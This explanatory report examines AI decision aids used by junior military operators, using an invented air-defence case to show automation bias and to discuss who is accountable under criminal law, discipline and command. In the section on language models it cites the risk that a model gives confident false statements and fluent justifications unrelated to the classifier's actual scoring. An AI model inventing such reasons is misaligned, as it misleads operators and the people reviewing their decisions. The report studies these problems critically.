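# AI decision aids for junior military operators: accountability and design

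## What these decision aids do and who uses them

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person information, a classification or a recommended action that the person can accept or reject. Armed forces have used simpler versions since the 1970s and are now giving newer ones to junior operators. These operators are enlisted members, non-commissioned officers such as corporals and sergeants, and company-grade officers (lieutenants and captains) who make a tactical decision or directly inform one. The junior operator remains accountable, meaning that someone who can impose consequences may require her to explain her decision. Weapons that select and engage targets without a person are a separate subject.

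In an invented case, a lieutenant has the night shift at an air-defence post. Her decision aid has labelled one of the thirty or so aircraft on her screen "hostile", with a score of 91 per cent. The aircraft is descending towards a fuel depot that her battery protects, and it has not replied to the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It may be an enemy bomber, or a friendly transport with a broken transponder, the device that sends the reply. She has about twenty seconds to accept the label, in which case the battery fires, or reject it and let the aircraft fly on towards the depot.

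Her commander, a lieutenant colonel, is forty kilometres away. Last week he signed the order that lets her act alone when time is this short, without any particular aircraft in mind. If something goes wrong, an investigator will review the incident months later, with a replay he can pause and the knowledge of what the aircraft was. He will ask the lieutenant why she agreed with the aid, or why she did not.

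### From radar echo to recommendation

Before the word "hostile" appears, the software has fused the radar echo, the missing reply and any flight plan into a single track, identified the track, and ranked it above the other twenty-nine. These tasks are typical. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, tactical units use AI mainly to fuse sensor data, recognise targets and classify threats, often inside a drone or a fire-control system and under tight time limits.

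Each job relies on the results of the one before, so an early mistake affects the later ones. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, began as a digital map on which personnel recorded Russian positions. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, too few people checked the entries, and wrong ones accumulated until commanders could not tell which reported vehicles and locations were real. A ranking based on such a map would have included the same errors without showing them.

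Some aids also recommend an action, such as which launcher should engage a target, and some draft a whole course of action, a plan setting out who does what, where, when and with what. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in a War on the Rocks article, software produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and evaluators rated 48 per cent of their plans viable. According to the article, the vendor had cleaned and arranged the data beforehand, and the exercise was a two-week sprint. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the plans unworkable, and a new lieutenant is not well placed to do that.

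### Rules, classifiers and language models

The term "AI" covers quite different techniques, and what an operator can sensibly check depends on how the aid produces its output. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to the term in *Stop Saying "AI"* because a criticism that holds for one type of military system may not hold for another.

Early decision aids ran on decision trees, which their developers improved by adding more knowledge of the field. A rule-based aid at the lieutenant's post might label an aircraft hostile if it has not replied to the query, is flying faster than a set speed, and is heading for a defended site. A person wrote that rule, and the lieutenant can in principle find out that it was the one that applied. But the rules can go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee. If they forgot about broken transponders, the aid will label a friendly transport hostile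 every time it meets the three conditions.

A machine-learning classifier is trained on examples instead of following written rules. Developers collect a large set of past tracks, images or recordings whose identity is already known, then adjust the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the known ones. Given a new track, the model computes a score for each possible label and the screen shows the highest. The method can handle material that nobody could write rules for, such as drone video, and it is fast. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* gives a time of 2.2 seconds for detecting Russian hardware. Speed does not show that a label is accurate, however, and the lieutenant's 91 per cent score means a 91 per cent chance of being right only if someone has compared past scores with what the aircraft turned out to be. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging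 Technology at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

Language models are trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next fragment of a word, and they answer a request by generating one fragment after another. This makes them suited to summarizing, writing reports, drafting plans and answering questions in plain English. The process does not by itself check a sentence against the radar picture. CSET lists the consequences as confident statements of wrong information, fabricated justifications, and users who become readier to accept a bad recommendation. If the lieutenant asks why the track is hostile, a language model could return a fluent paragraph of reasons that played no part in the classifier's score.

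A junior operator may not know which technique produces which part of her screen. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir, in which image classifiers detect vehicles and structures, alerts follow rules the user sets, and another interface takes questions in ordinary language. Advice to "check the AI" is of little use to someone using all of these at once.

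### Systems in use in late 2026

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017. Palantir develops the system and the government owns it. It gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts, and American forces have used it in war against Iran. Every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters for a region or function) uses it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the department has extended it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described a memo with plans to make Maven a programme of record, which brings stable funding.

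Delta does a comparable job for Ukraine but is used further down the ranks. It had about 50 registered users when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and now has more than 200,000. The defence minister authorised it for all levels of the forces in August 2025. Radio Tavisupleba's *როგორ შეცვალა გაციფრულებამ და ხელოვნურმა ინტელექტმა ომი უკრაინაში*, a Georgian-language report, describes a live map of both sides' positions, a video service that applies AI to drone footage, and a module called Target Hub that distributes targets among neighbouring units so that they do not strike the same thing twice. Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026) describes another module, Mission Control, in which drone crews enter the drone type, launch point, route and task of each flight. Kropyva, a narrower system, links Ukrainian artillery units and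 supplies maps, satellite images and coordinates, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Nhóm tin tặc Berkut RF làm tê liệt hệ thống điều khiển*.

COA-GPT, a prototype from US Army researchers, uses a language model to draft courses of action. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, is a general platform for language models. Its first tool, a government version of Google's Gemini, is cleared for unclassified information (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*). The department has since added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A senior official said that more than 2 million people used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Most of this use is paperwork, but some is close to tactical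 work. An Army captain whose team builds tools on GenAI.mil and Maven says that one of them cut the time to write a spot report, a short account of something observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). His figure is self-reported and measures only time saved, so it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

Access has widened since the start of October 2026. The analyst Rob Lee, quoted by Radio Tavisupleba, says Delta is open even to junior commanders, with some limits, whereas the US Army tends to keep such information to a smaller group for fear of leaks. The US Marine Corps, however, has expanded access to Maven. Its earlier licence covered selected commands on a secret network, while the new one lets personnel "at any echelon" get accounts on any network they are authorized to use, according to Terrill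 (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, so use could still grow considerably. The US Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to write applications for its own new command software, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. In November Germany signed a letter of intent to develop Delta jointly and bring it into its armed forces, but Ukraine will keep its combat data to itself, according to Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026).

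Supervision has not kept up, at least in Washington. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. These figures make it less safe to assume that someone higher up has taught the lieutenant what her aid cannot do, though they do not prove that any unit received a bad one.

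### Why the decision sits with a lieutenant

Western armies deliberately give junior personnel decisions with such consequences, under a doctrine called mission command, in which orders state the aim and leave the method to subordinates. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) describe the US Army's version as resting on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. NATO defines mission command in terms of centralised intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this wording is too weak, since even the Russian system of detailed orders leaves execution to subordinates, and that superiors should fix the intent and as little else as possible. In the invented case, the colonel's intent is to protect the depot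 without shooting down friendly aircraft, and the lieutenant has to judge whether this aircraft is friendly.

The Prussian army developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds outgrew what a general could direct in person. Since the 1990s, some writers have predicted that digital networks would end it, because a senior officer who sees everything is tempted to direct everything. A colonel who shares the lieutenant's screen could take the decision back if he had a few hours, but he hardly can in twenty seconds. Planners also seem to want the aids used lower in the chain of command. Jensen and Kwon open with an imagined battle in 2028 in which algorithms generate options for an infantry company, and platoon leaders, normally lieutenants, refine them and issue the orders.

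The term "strategic corporal", the most familiar name for the junior leader's position, comes from a 1999 article by General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps. He pictured Marines fighting a battle, keeping the peace and delivering aid within three neighbouring city blocks. A corporal there, leading perhaps four people, may lose the mission or get civilians killed if he waits for instructions from a distant headquarters, so he makes decisions with consequences far beyond those usual for his rank. Krulak concluded that leaders at the lowest level need training for such decisions. Superiors who review the corporal's choice afterwards may also prosecute him for it.

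A general makes larger decisions than a lieutenant, but not under the same conditions. The War on the Rocks article explains that no commander can absorb all the data, so each section of his staff analyses part of it and gives him a judgement he can use. Experienced staff can challenge a machine's proposal before it reaches him. A lieutenant receives the proposal without this review, and she has seen fewer real attacks to compare it with. Wartime can shorten a junior operator's preparation further. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Some of Ukraine’s artillery soldiers were TikTokers yesterday, ComBat Vision says* that, according to the Ukrainian firm ComBat Vision, artillery recruits now arrive less prepared. The firm makes a training tool for such recruits, so it has a reason to say this.

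Rank also matters. Overruling a recommendation is a normal part of a general's job. A lieutenant who rejects the label is trusting her own judgement over equipment that her service bought and told her to use, and if the depot burns, she will have to defend that decision to her superiors. If she accepts the label and the aircraft was a transport, she took the last human action before the missile. Her decision is a single timestamped keystroke, whereas a staff recommendation passes through many people.

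### Relying on the aid too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, as when the lieutenant accepts the label "hostile" for the friendly transport. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when she watches the labelled track and does not look at an unlabelled cruise missile crossing the edge of her screen. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that junior tactical leaders will follow recommendations without further scrutiny as confidence in AI grows, especially under time pressure. This is a forecast about junior leaders, although the article cites studies in which operators under pressure often did the same.

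How far an operator should rely on an aid's label depends on how common hostile aircraft are, as well as on the aid's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid labels as hostile 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 2 per cent of the others, and that one aircraft in a hundred is hostile. Among 10,000 aircraft, the aid would correctly label 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly label 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 293 labels would be right, so an operator who had heard that the aid was "95 per cent accurate" and accepted every label would be wrong about two times in three. If half the aircraft were hostile, the same aid's label would be right about 98 times in 100. Accepting it would then usually be sensible, and an occasional commission error would not be evidence of bias.

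The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, the lieutenant might reject a correct "hostile" label because the aid gave the same label to a flock of geese the week before, and so let the bomber reach the depot.

Calibrated reliance means following the aid when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a lieutenant would accept the aid's "hostile" label for a fast, low track if the aid has a good record on such tracks, but reject it if a transport on the same route had reported an electrical fault ten minutes earlier.

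## Settling who answers for an assisted decision

Suppose the lieutenant accepts the "hostile" label, the battery fires, and the aircraft turns out to be a chartered civilian transport with an electrical fault. A criminal court would ask whether she committed an offence, which depends largely on what she knew and intended. Her superiors could discipline her for neglecting a duty even if no war crime took place. They could also remove her or the colonel if they lost confidence in either. The passengers' families would ask whether she deserves the blame, whatever a tribunal finds. The criminal, disciplinary, command and moral questions have different tests, and a person can fail one and pass the rest.

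### What a criminal court must find

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise, so a prosecutor would have to show that the lieutenant meant to attack civilians. Article 32 excludes responsibility when a mistake of fact removes the required intent or knowledge, and sincere belief in a false label is such a mistake.

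International courts have differed on whether recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for guilt. ICC judges have read Article 30 as excluding it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* judgment of 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. An operator who accepted every label without reading it, aware that some were wrong, might therefore be guilty on the Yugoslav tribunal's reading but not on the ICC's.

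If the transport had carried soldiers from the lieutenant's own side, these rules would hardly apply, because the law of war defines an attack as violence against the adversary. National law would still apply, and an American court-martial can convict for negligent homicide on simple negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

The lieutenant might reply that she had orders to follow the aid. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows a defence of superior orders only if she was legally obliged to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the similar American rule, the defence fails if she knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Both rules concern orders from people, so she cannot plead obedience to a label on a screen. But if the colonel had told her to fire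 at every track with a score above 90 per cent, that would be an order, and the court would also have to ask what he knew when he gave it.

### Precautions and the information available

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. For operations in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which the Red Cross commentary of 1987 treats as slightly less demanding. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

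States have disagreed about whether a lieutenant "decides upon" an attack. Switzerland feared that the wording would burden junior personnel with their superiors' responsibilities. When it ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that the main precautions bound only commanders at battalion level and above. It withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain's military manual bases the duty on discretion instead of rank, so it can apply to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Britain also declared that only people with the authority and practical possibility of cancelling an attack have a duty to do so. Under the British approach, the lieutenant has a duty because she can refuse to fire, but its extent depends on what she can do in twenty seconds. The colonel also has a duty because he planned the conditions under which she fires.

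Courts judge a decision on what the person making it could reasonably have known at the time. The rule goes back to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have believed that the danger, as it appeared to him, justified the decision. The rule does not excuse carelessness. In *Galić*, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have concluded by making reasonable use of the information available.

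A decision aid makes it harder to settle what information was "available" to an operator. Suppose the transport's crew reported their electrical fault ten minutes before the shot, and air traffic control logged it. A court could expect the lieutenant to have checked the log if it was one tap away on her screen, but not if she could reach it only through a two-minute telephone call. The engineers who choose which data reach her screen therefore help determine what a court can expect of her.

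### Dereliction, command and moral blame

Military discipline covers much more conduct than war-crimes law. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty requires proof that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. The duty may come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standard procedure or the custom of the service. Under the 2019 *Manual for Courts-Martial*, simple neglect carries up to three months' confinement, or up to eighteen months if it causes death or grievous injury.

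The offence has no separate element of control, so a line in a unit procedure such as "the operator will verify all hostile labels" can create the duty even if nobody has given the operator a way to verify them. She would have to argue that a careful person in her position could have done no more. The *Manual* does exempt ineptitude, giving the example of a recruit who tries earnestly throughout rifle training but still fails to qualify. An untrained operator who did her best with a confusing aid could draw on that example.

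Command accountability has a criminal form and an administrative one. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly, he knew or should have known about the crimes, and he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country. They held that the law does not require a commander to take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a remote commander can do.

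Administrative responsibility does not require a crime. US Army doctrine holds commanders responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do, and a superior can relieve the colonel without proving that he knew of any fault in the aid. The lieutenant is responsible in the same way for the crew on her shift.

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually tied moral blame to knowledge and control. Ignorance excuses a person unless it is her own fault, as it would be if the lieutenant had skipped the briefing on broken transponders. Her moral duty may also go beyond her written one. If she suspected the aid was faulty and told nobody, she deserves some blame even if no procedure required a report. Blaming the integrator too does not reduce her blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

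### What Directive 3000.09 requires

These general laws do not mention decision aids. The closest American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a system, colonel and lieutenant alike, must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The heads of combatant commands must also keep each system's use consistent with its design, testing and operator training.

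The directive requires the military services to provide an interface that a trained operator can readily understand and that shows which actions are the operator's and which the system will perform. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes, and the services must design systems to make failures less likely. An investigator who attributes a failure to operator error has therefore not finished the inquiry, because the directive expects designers to have planned for such errors.

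Whether these duties apply to an aid that only advises depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. The directive counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it cues or prioritises targets while an operator keeps the decision to select them. It therefore covers the lieutenant's classifier if the classifier is part of the battery's fire-control system. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so if the same classifier ran on a separate map and a sergeant radioed the label to her, the services could argue that none of these duties applied. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

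Even where the directive applies, it does not require purely semi-autonomous systems to undergo the senior review that many autonomous weapons need. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not define "appropriate levels". Its ethical principles make defence personnel "responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI but do not divide that responsibility among them.

The directive is under revision, but the outcome is unclear. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was feasible for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to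 the defence secretary with concerns that haste could weaken testing and operators' judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023. A unit should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 wording.

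The presidential memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders answerable "at every level of command", but for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, so it does not settle the lieutenant's position. A change in targeting doctrine may affect her more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The lieutenant would then answer for failing to interrupt an attack rather than for starting one, as she does now. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

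Britain's equivalent policy, JSP 936, has a wider scope. Published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, it covers AI throughout defence, so the classifier would still fall under it if moved to a separate map. The policy calls for clear human responsibility across a system's life and for senior officers responsible for AI in each main defence organisation. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) cites a critic who calls it "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and finds that it lacks meaningful human control. A named senior officer gives investigators a starting point above the battery, but somebody still has to decide who checks labels on the night shift.

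### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. A manufacturer answers for an ordinary machine because it can predict what the machine will do, and an operator answers because she can follow the instructions. Neither has that control over a machine that keeps changing its own rules in use. In Matthias's view, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, and society must either stop using these machines or accept the gap.

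Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commander to control fully and too little to be held responsible themselves.

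Neither argument transfers easily to decision aids. The lieutenant selects the target, so Sparrow's case of an attack that no person chose does not arise. Many classifiers also stay fixed between updates, so testers can measure a stable system. A person can be responsible for errors without predicting each one. An artillery commander cannot say where a particular shell will land, but he knows how widely shells scatter and answers for firing near a village. A colonel who knows how often an aid mislabels transports is in much the same position. The comparison fails if nobody has measured the error rate in his sector, or if the model changes after the measurement.

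Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, holds that someone is already accountable under existing law, because a person decides to field and use even an autonomous weapon. He is right that automating a step does not cancel the duties of the people around it. But Article 28 makes a commander liable only for crimes by his forces, and if the lieutenant made an honest mistake, there was probably no crime. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic made a related objection about autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

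This leaves a gap in criminal law, but the gap predates decision aids, since an honest officer who relies on a mistaken human scout may also escape conviction. For autonomous weapons, Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) suggests a remedy outside criminal law, in which states would pay for serious violations even if no individual had a guilty mind. For decision aids, discipline and command accountability can deal with most of the remaining cases, provided that people other than the operator have duties they can breach.

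### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more about blaming the wrong person than about finding nobody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who becomes a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

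One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They made a real error, but someone else had created the conditions for it. The lieutenant could make a similar error if she takes "91 per cent", an unchecked score, for a probability.

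Elish draws on a small set of civilian accidents, chosen because they fit the pattern. They show that blame can shift to the operator, but not how often it does or whether the same happens in armed forces. In some cases the operator also deserves part of the blame. In one case Elish discusses, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and police said the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. The crumple-zone argument is a good reason to examine what an operator could control, but it doesn't prove that the operator was blameless.

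Müller and his co-authors divide the people around an AI system into developers, who create it, users, and integrators. They focus on integrators, who come between the other two groups and fit the system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or human factors specialists. In a preprint of the article, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", which leaves integrators out.

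Müller and colleagues cite the Signal chat in which senior American officials discussed an attack on Yemen in 2025 with a journalist present. A phone had stored the journalist's number under an official's name after an automatic contact suggestion, and nobody had the job of checking how the app and the phone would work together. The encryption was not broken. They write about decisions to go to war, where it may be impossible to establish that the advice was wrong. A tactical unit can usually learn later what an aircraft was, so it can hold an integrator to a measurable result. Müller and colleagues' case for integrators is conceptual and includes no count of failures that better integration would have prevented.

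Some evidence suggests that people upstream of the operator do not know their duties. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, conducted for its October report on the Pentagon, of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also guidance in a memo, so an official who ignores them may not breach a binding duty.

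The Pentagon can assign such duties. An instruction in force since 8 September makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction covers software development, not the accuracy of a classifier's advice, but a similar rule could name who answers for the lieutenant's data feeds.

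American law gives contractors considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court barred design-defect claims against a military supplier if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of any dangers it knew of and the government did not. A developer therefore has a legal reason to put a warning in writing for the government, but less reason to make sure it reaches the junior operator.

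### One wrong recommendation and five people

The table traces the fictional shooting back through the people who could have prevented it. The lieutenant called the aircraft by radio, as her procedure required, but the electrical fault had disabled both its radio and its transponder.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly all friendly aircraft in the training data answered the query, so the model treats silence as a strong sign of an enemy | The training data and the list of known limits | Disclose the weakness. She did, on page 40 of a technical document |
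| Tester | Of 2,000 trial tracks, six were friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and the aid called four of them hostile | The mix of trials and the content of the summary | Report results for the conditions the battery would meet. His summary gave only the overall accuracy, 96 per cent |
| Integrator | The four errors, and the existence of an air traffic log of electrical faults | The data feeds and what the screen shows | Fit the aid to the battery's work and pass on its limits. She left out the log to save three weeks, and told nobody |
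| Commander | The 96 per cent figure, and that charter flights passed the depot every night | The flight routes, the staffing and the order to fire | Take feasible precautions and ask whether the tests matched his sector. He did not ask |
| Lieutenant | The label, the score, the descent and the silence | Whether to accept or reject, within twenty seconds | Call the aircraft, assess the track and decide. She did all of these |

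The aid mislabelled four of the six unusual tracks, which made up 0.3 per cent of the trial. Mislabelling all six would have lowered overall accuracy by only another 0.1 percentage points, so the colonel could not have found the problem in the figure he received. Six tracks are too few for a reliable error rate, but four errors should have prompted more tests.

On these facts, nobody is likely to be convicted of a war crime, because nobody meant to attack civilians. A dereliction charge against the lieutenant would be weak because she performed her duties. The tester, the integrator and the colonel have more to explain, since the colonel knew about the charter flights and never asked how the aid handled them. But if the integrator is a civilian contractor, Article 92 probably will not apply to her, and she may have a duty only if a contract specifies it.

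Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the fault report had been on the lieutenant's screen and she had ignored it, she could face a dereliction charge. If the colonel had read about the four errors and left his order unchanged, the case against him would be much stronger. If the developer had hidden the weakness, her company could lose its protection under *Boyle*.

### Finding a duty without control

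A unit can check for this problem before anyone is hurt. For each duty in the lieutenant's written orders, it identifies the information, authority and time she needs, then times her performing the duty at her own post. Suppose her procedure tells her to compare the label with the flight plan (12 seconds), call the aircraft (15 seconds) and ask the neighbouring battery (10 seconds). These steps take 37 seconds in total, but she has only 20. On a night like the one in the invented example, she must either break the procedure or fire too late, and an investigator could fault her for either.

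Orders can also overstate how much control the lieutenant has. One warning sign is an instruction to "verify" that names no independent source to verify against. Another is a list of the aid's limits in a document she lacks the clearance to open. She also has less control than the order suggests if she needs the colonel's permission to reject a label but not to accept one, or if a software update can change the aid between shifts without notice to her.

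The unit should then reverse the check by listing everything that people above the lieutenant can change and identifying whose written duty each item is. In the example, the integrator could have connected the fault log, but that was not her written duty. If the unit finds such an item, it can assign the duty to the person with the control or give the lieutenant the means to do the job herself. If neither is possible, the colonel should either strike the duty from the lieutenant's orders and sign for the remaining risk, or withdraw the permission to fire alone.

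## Choosing what the operator is judged on

Once the lieutenant's written duties match what she can control, the colonel has to decide what to ask when he reviews her work. Under outcome accountability, he would ask whether each aircraft was what she thought it was. Under process accountability, he would ask how she reached her decision, including what she checked and how she interpreted it. His choice matters before any incident, because people who expect to explain a decision often make it differently.

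### How expecting to explain a decision changes it

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability improves judgement only under certain conditions. People thought more carefully if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about accuracy and reasoning than about a particular result. People then looked for flaws in their own argument because they could not predict which ones the audience would notice. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it. Those who had already committed themselves when they learned they would have to explain their decision put their effort into defending it.

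Blaming a lieutenant after a shooting cannot improve the decision that led to it, but it can influence later operators, who learn of the blame before making their own decisions. Suppose a colonel tells his lieutenants to use their judgement and then removes one for rejecting a label that proved correct. The others will treat the removal, rather than the order, as the real standard.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that people outside the laboratory usually know their audience. The lieutenant certainly knows her colonel, but he can still keep his opinion of the aid to himself. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, argues that accountable people favour the decision style their reviewers prefer. In its example of an advertising agency, the research staff lean towards numbers and the creative staff towards empathy and personal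 judgement. A lieutenant whose colonel is proud of the new aid might likewise cite its score, and one whose colonel distrusts it might cite the aircraft's manoeuvres, without either looking harder at the track.

Many researchers prefer process accountability. For example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996) that holding people accountable for the process improved their judgements, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not. This is probably because answering for results they only partly control gives people more to worry about without helping them decide what to do.

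The advantage of process accountability may depend on the task. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found it in tasks where each piece of evidence counts for or against an answer regardless of the others, but not in tasks where the meaning of one piece depends on another. The lieutenant's work is partly of the second kind. An aircraft's silence suggests an enemy, unless its crew has just reported an electrical fault that would explain the silence. Process accountability might get her to look for the fault report without making her any better at interpreting it.

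### Experiments with students and pilots

Much of the evidence on accountability and decision aids comes from a flight task that students perform on a desktop computer. They use a joystick to follow a moving target, watch four gauges, press a button when their aircraft passes a point on a map, and receive messages from an automated monitor. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes 40 students who knew the monitor could be wrong and the other instruments were always right. The monitor gave each student six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9. Their training had told them they were primarily responsible for all decisions, but this was not enough to prevent commission errors, in which an operator follows an automated aid's wrong instruction.

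*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task and varied what students expected to justify. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked the target, and one group was not accountable for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not. An air-defence unit that reviews only how quickly its lieutenants respond should not expect them to check labels more carefully.

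This result concerns accuracy, which is an outcome, but a student in the simulator could always find the right answer by reading the gauges. The lieutenant can make every check available to her and still shoot down a transport, so the result does not count against judging her on her process.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) used a task closer to hers. Fifty-two undergraduates performed simulated combat identification with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the 60 per cent aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Accountability seems to have compensated for the worse aid, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because, if the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of aid and accountability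 had only 13 students.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation missed some events and gave false information about others. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on performance. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar association among students and commercial pilots.

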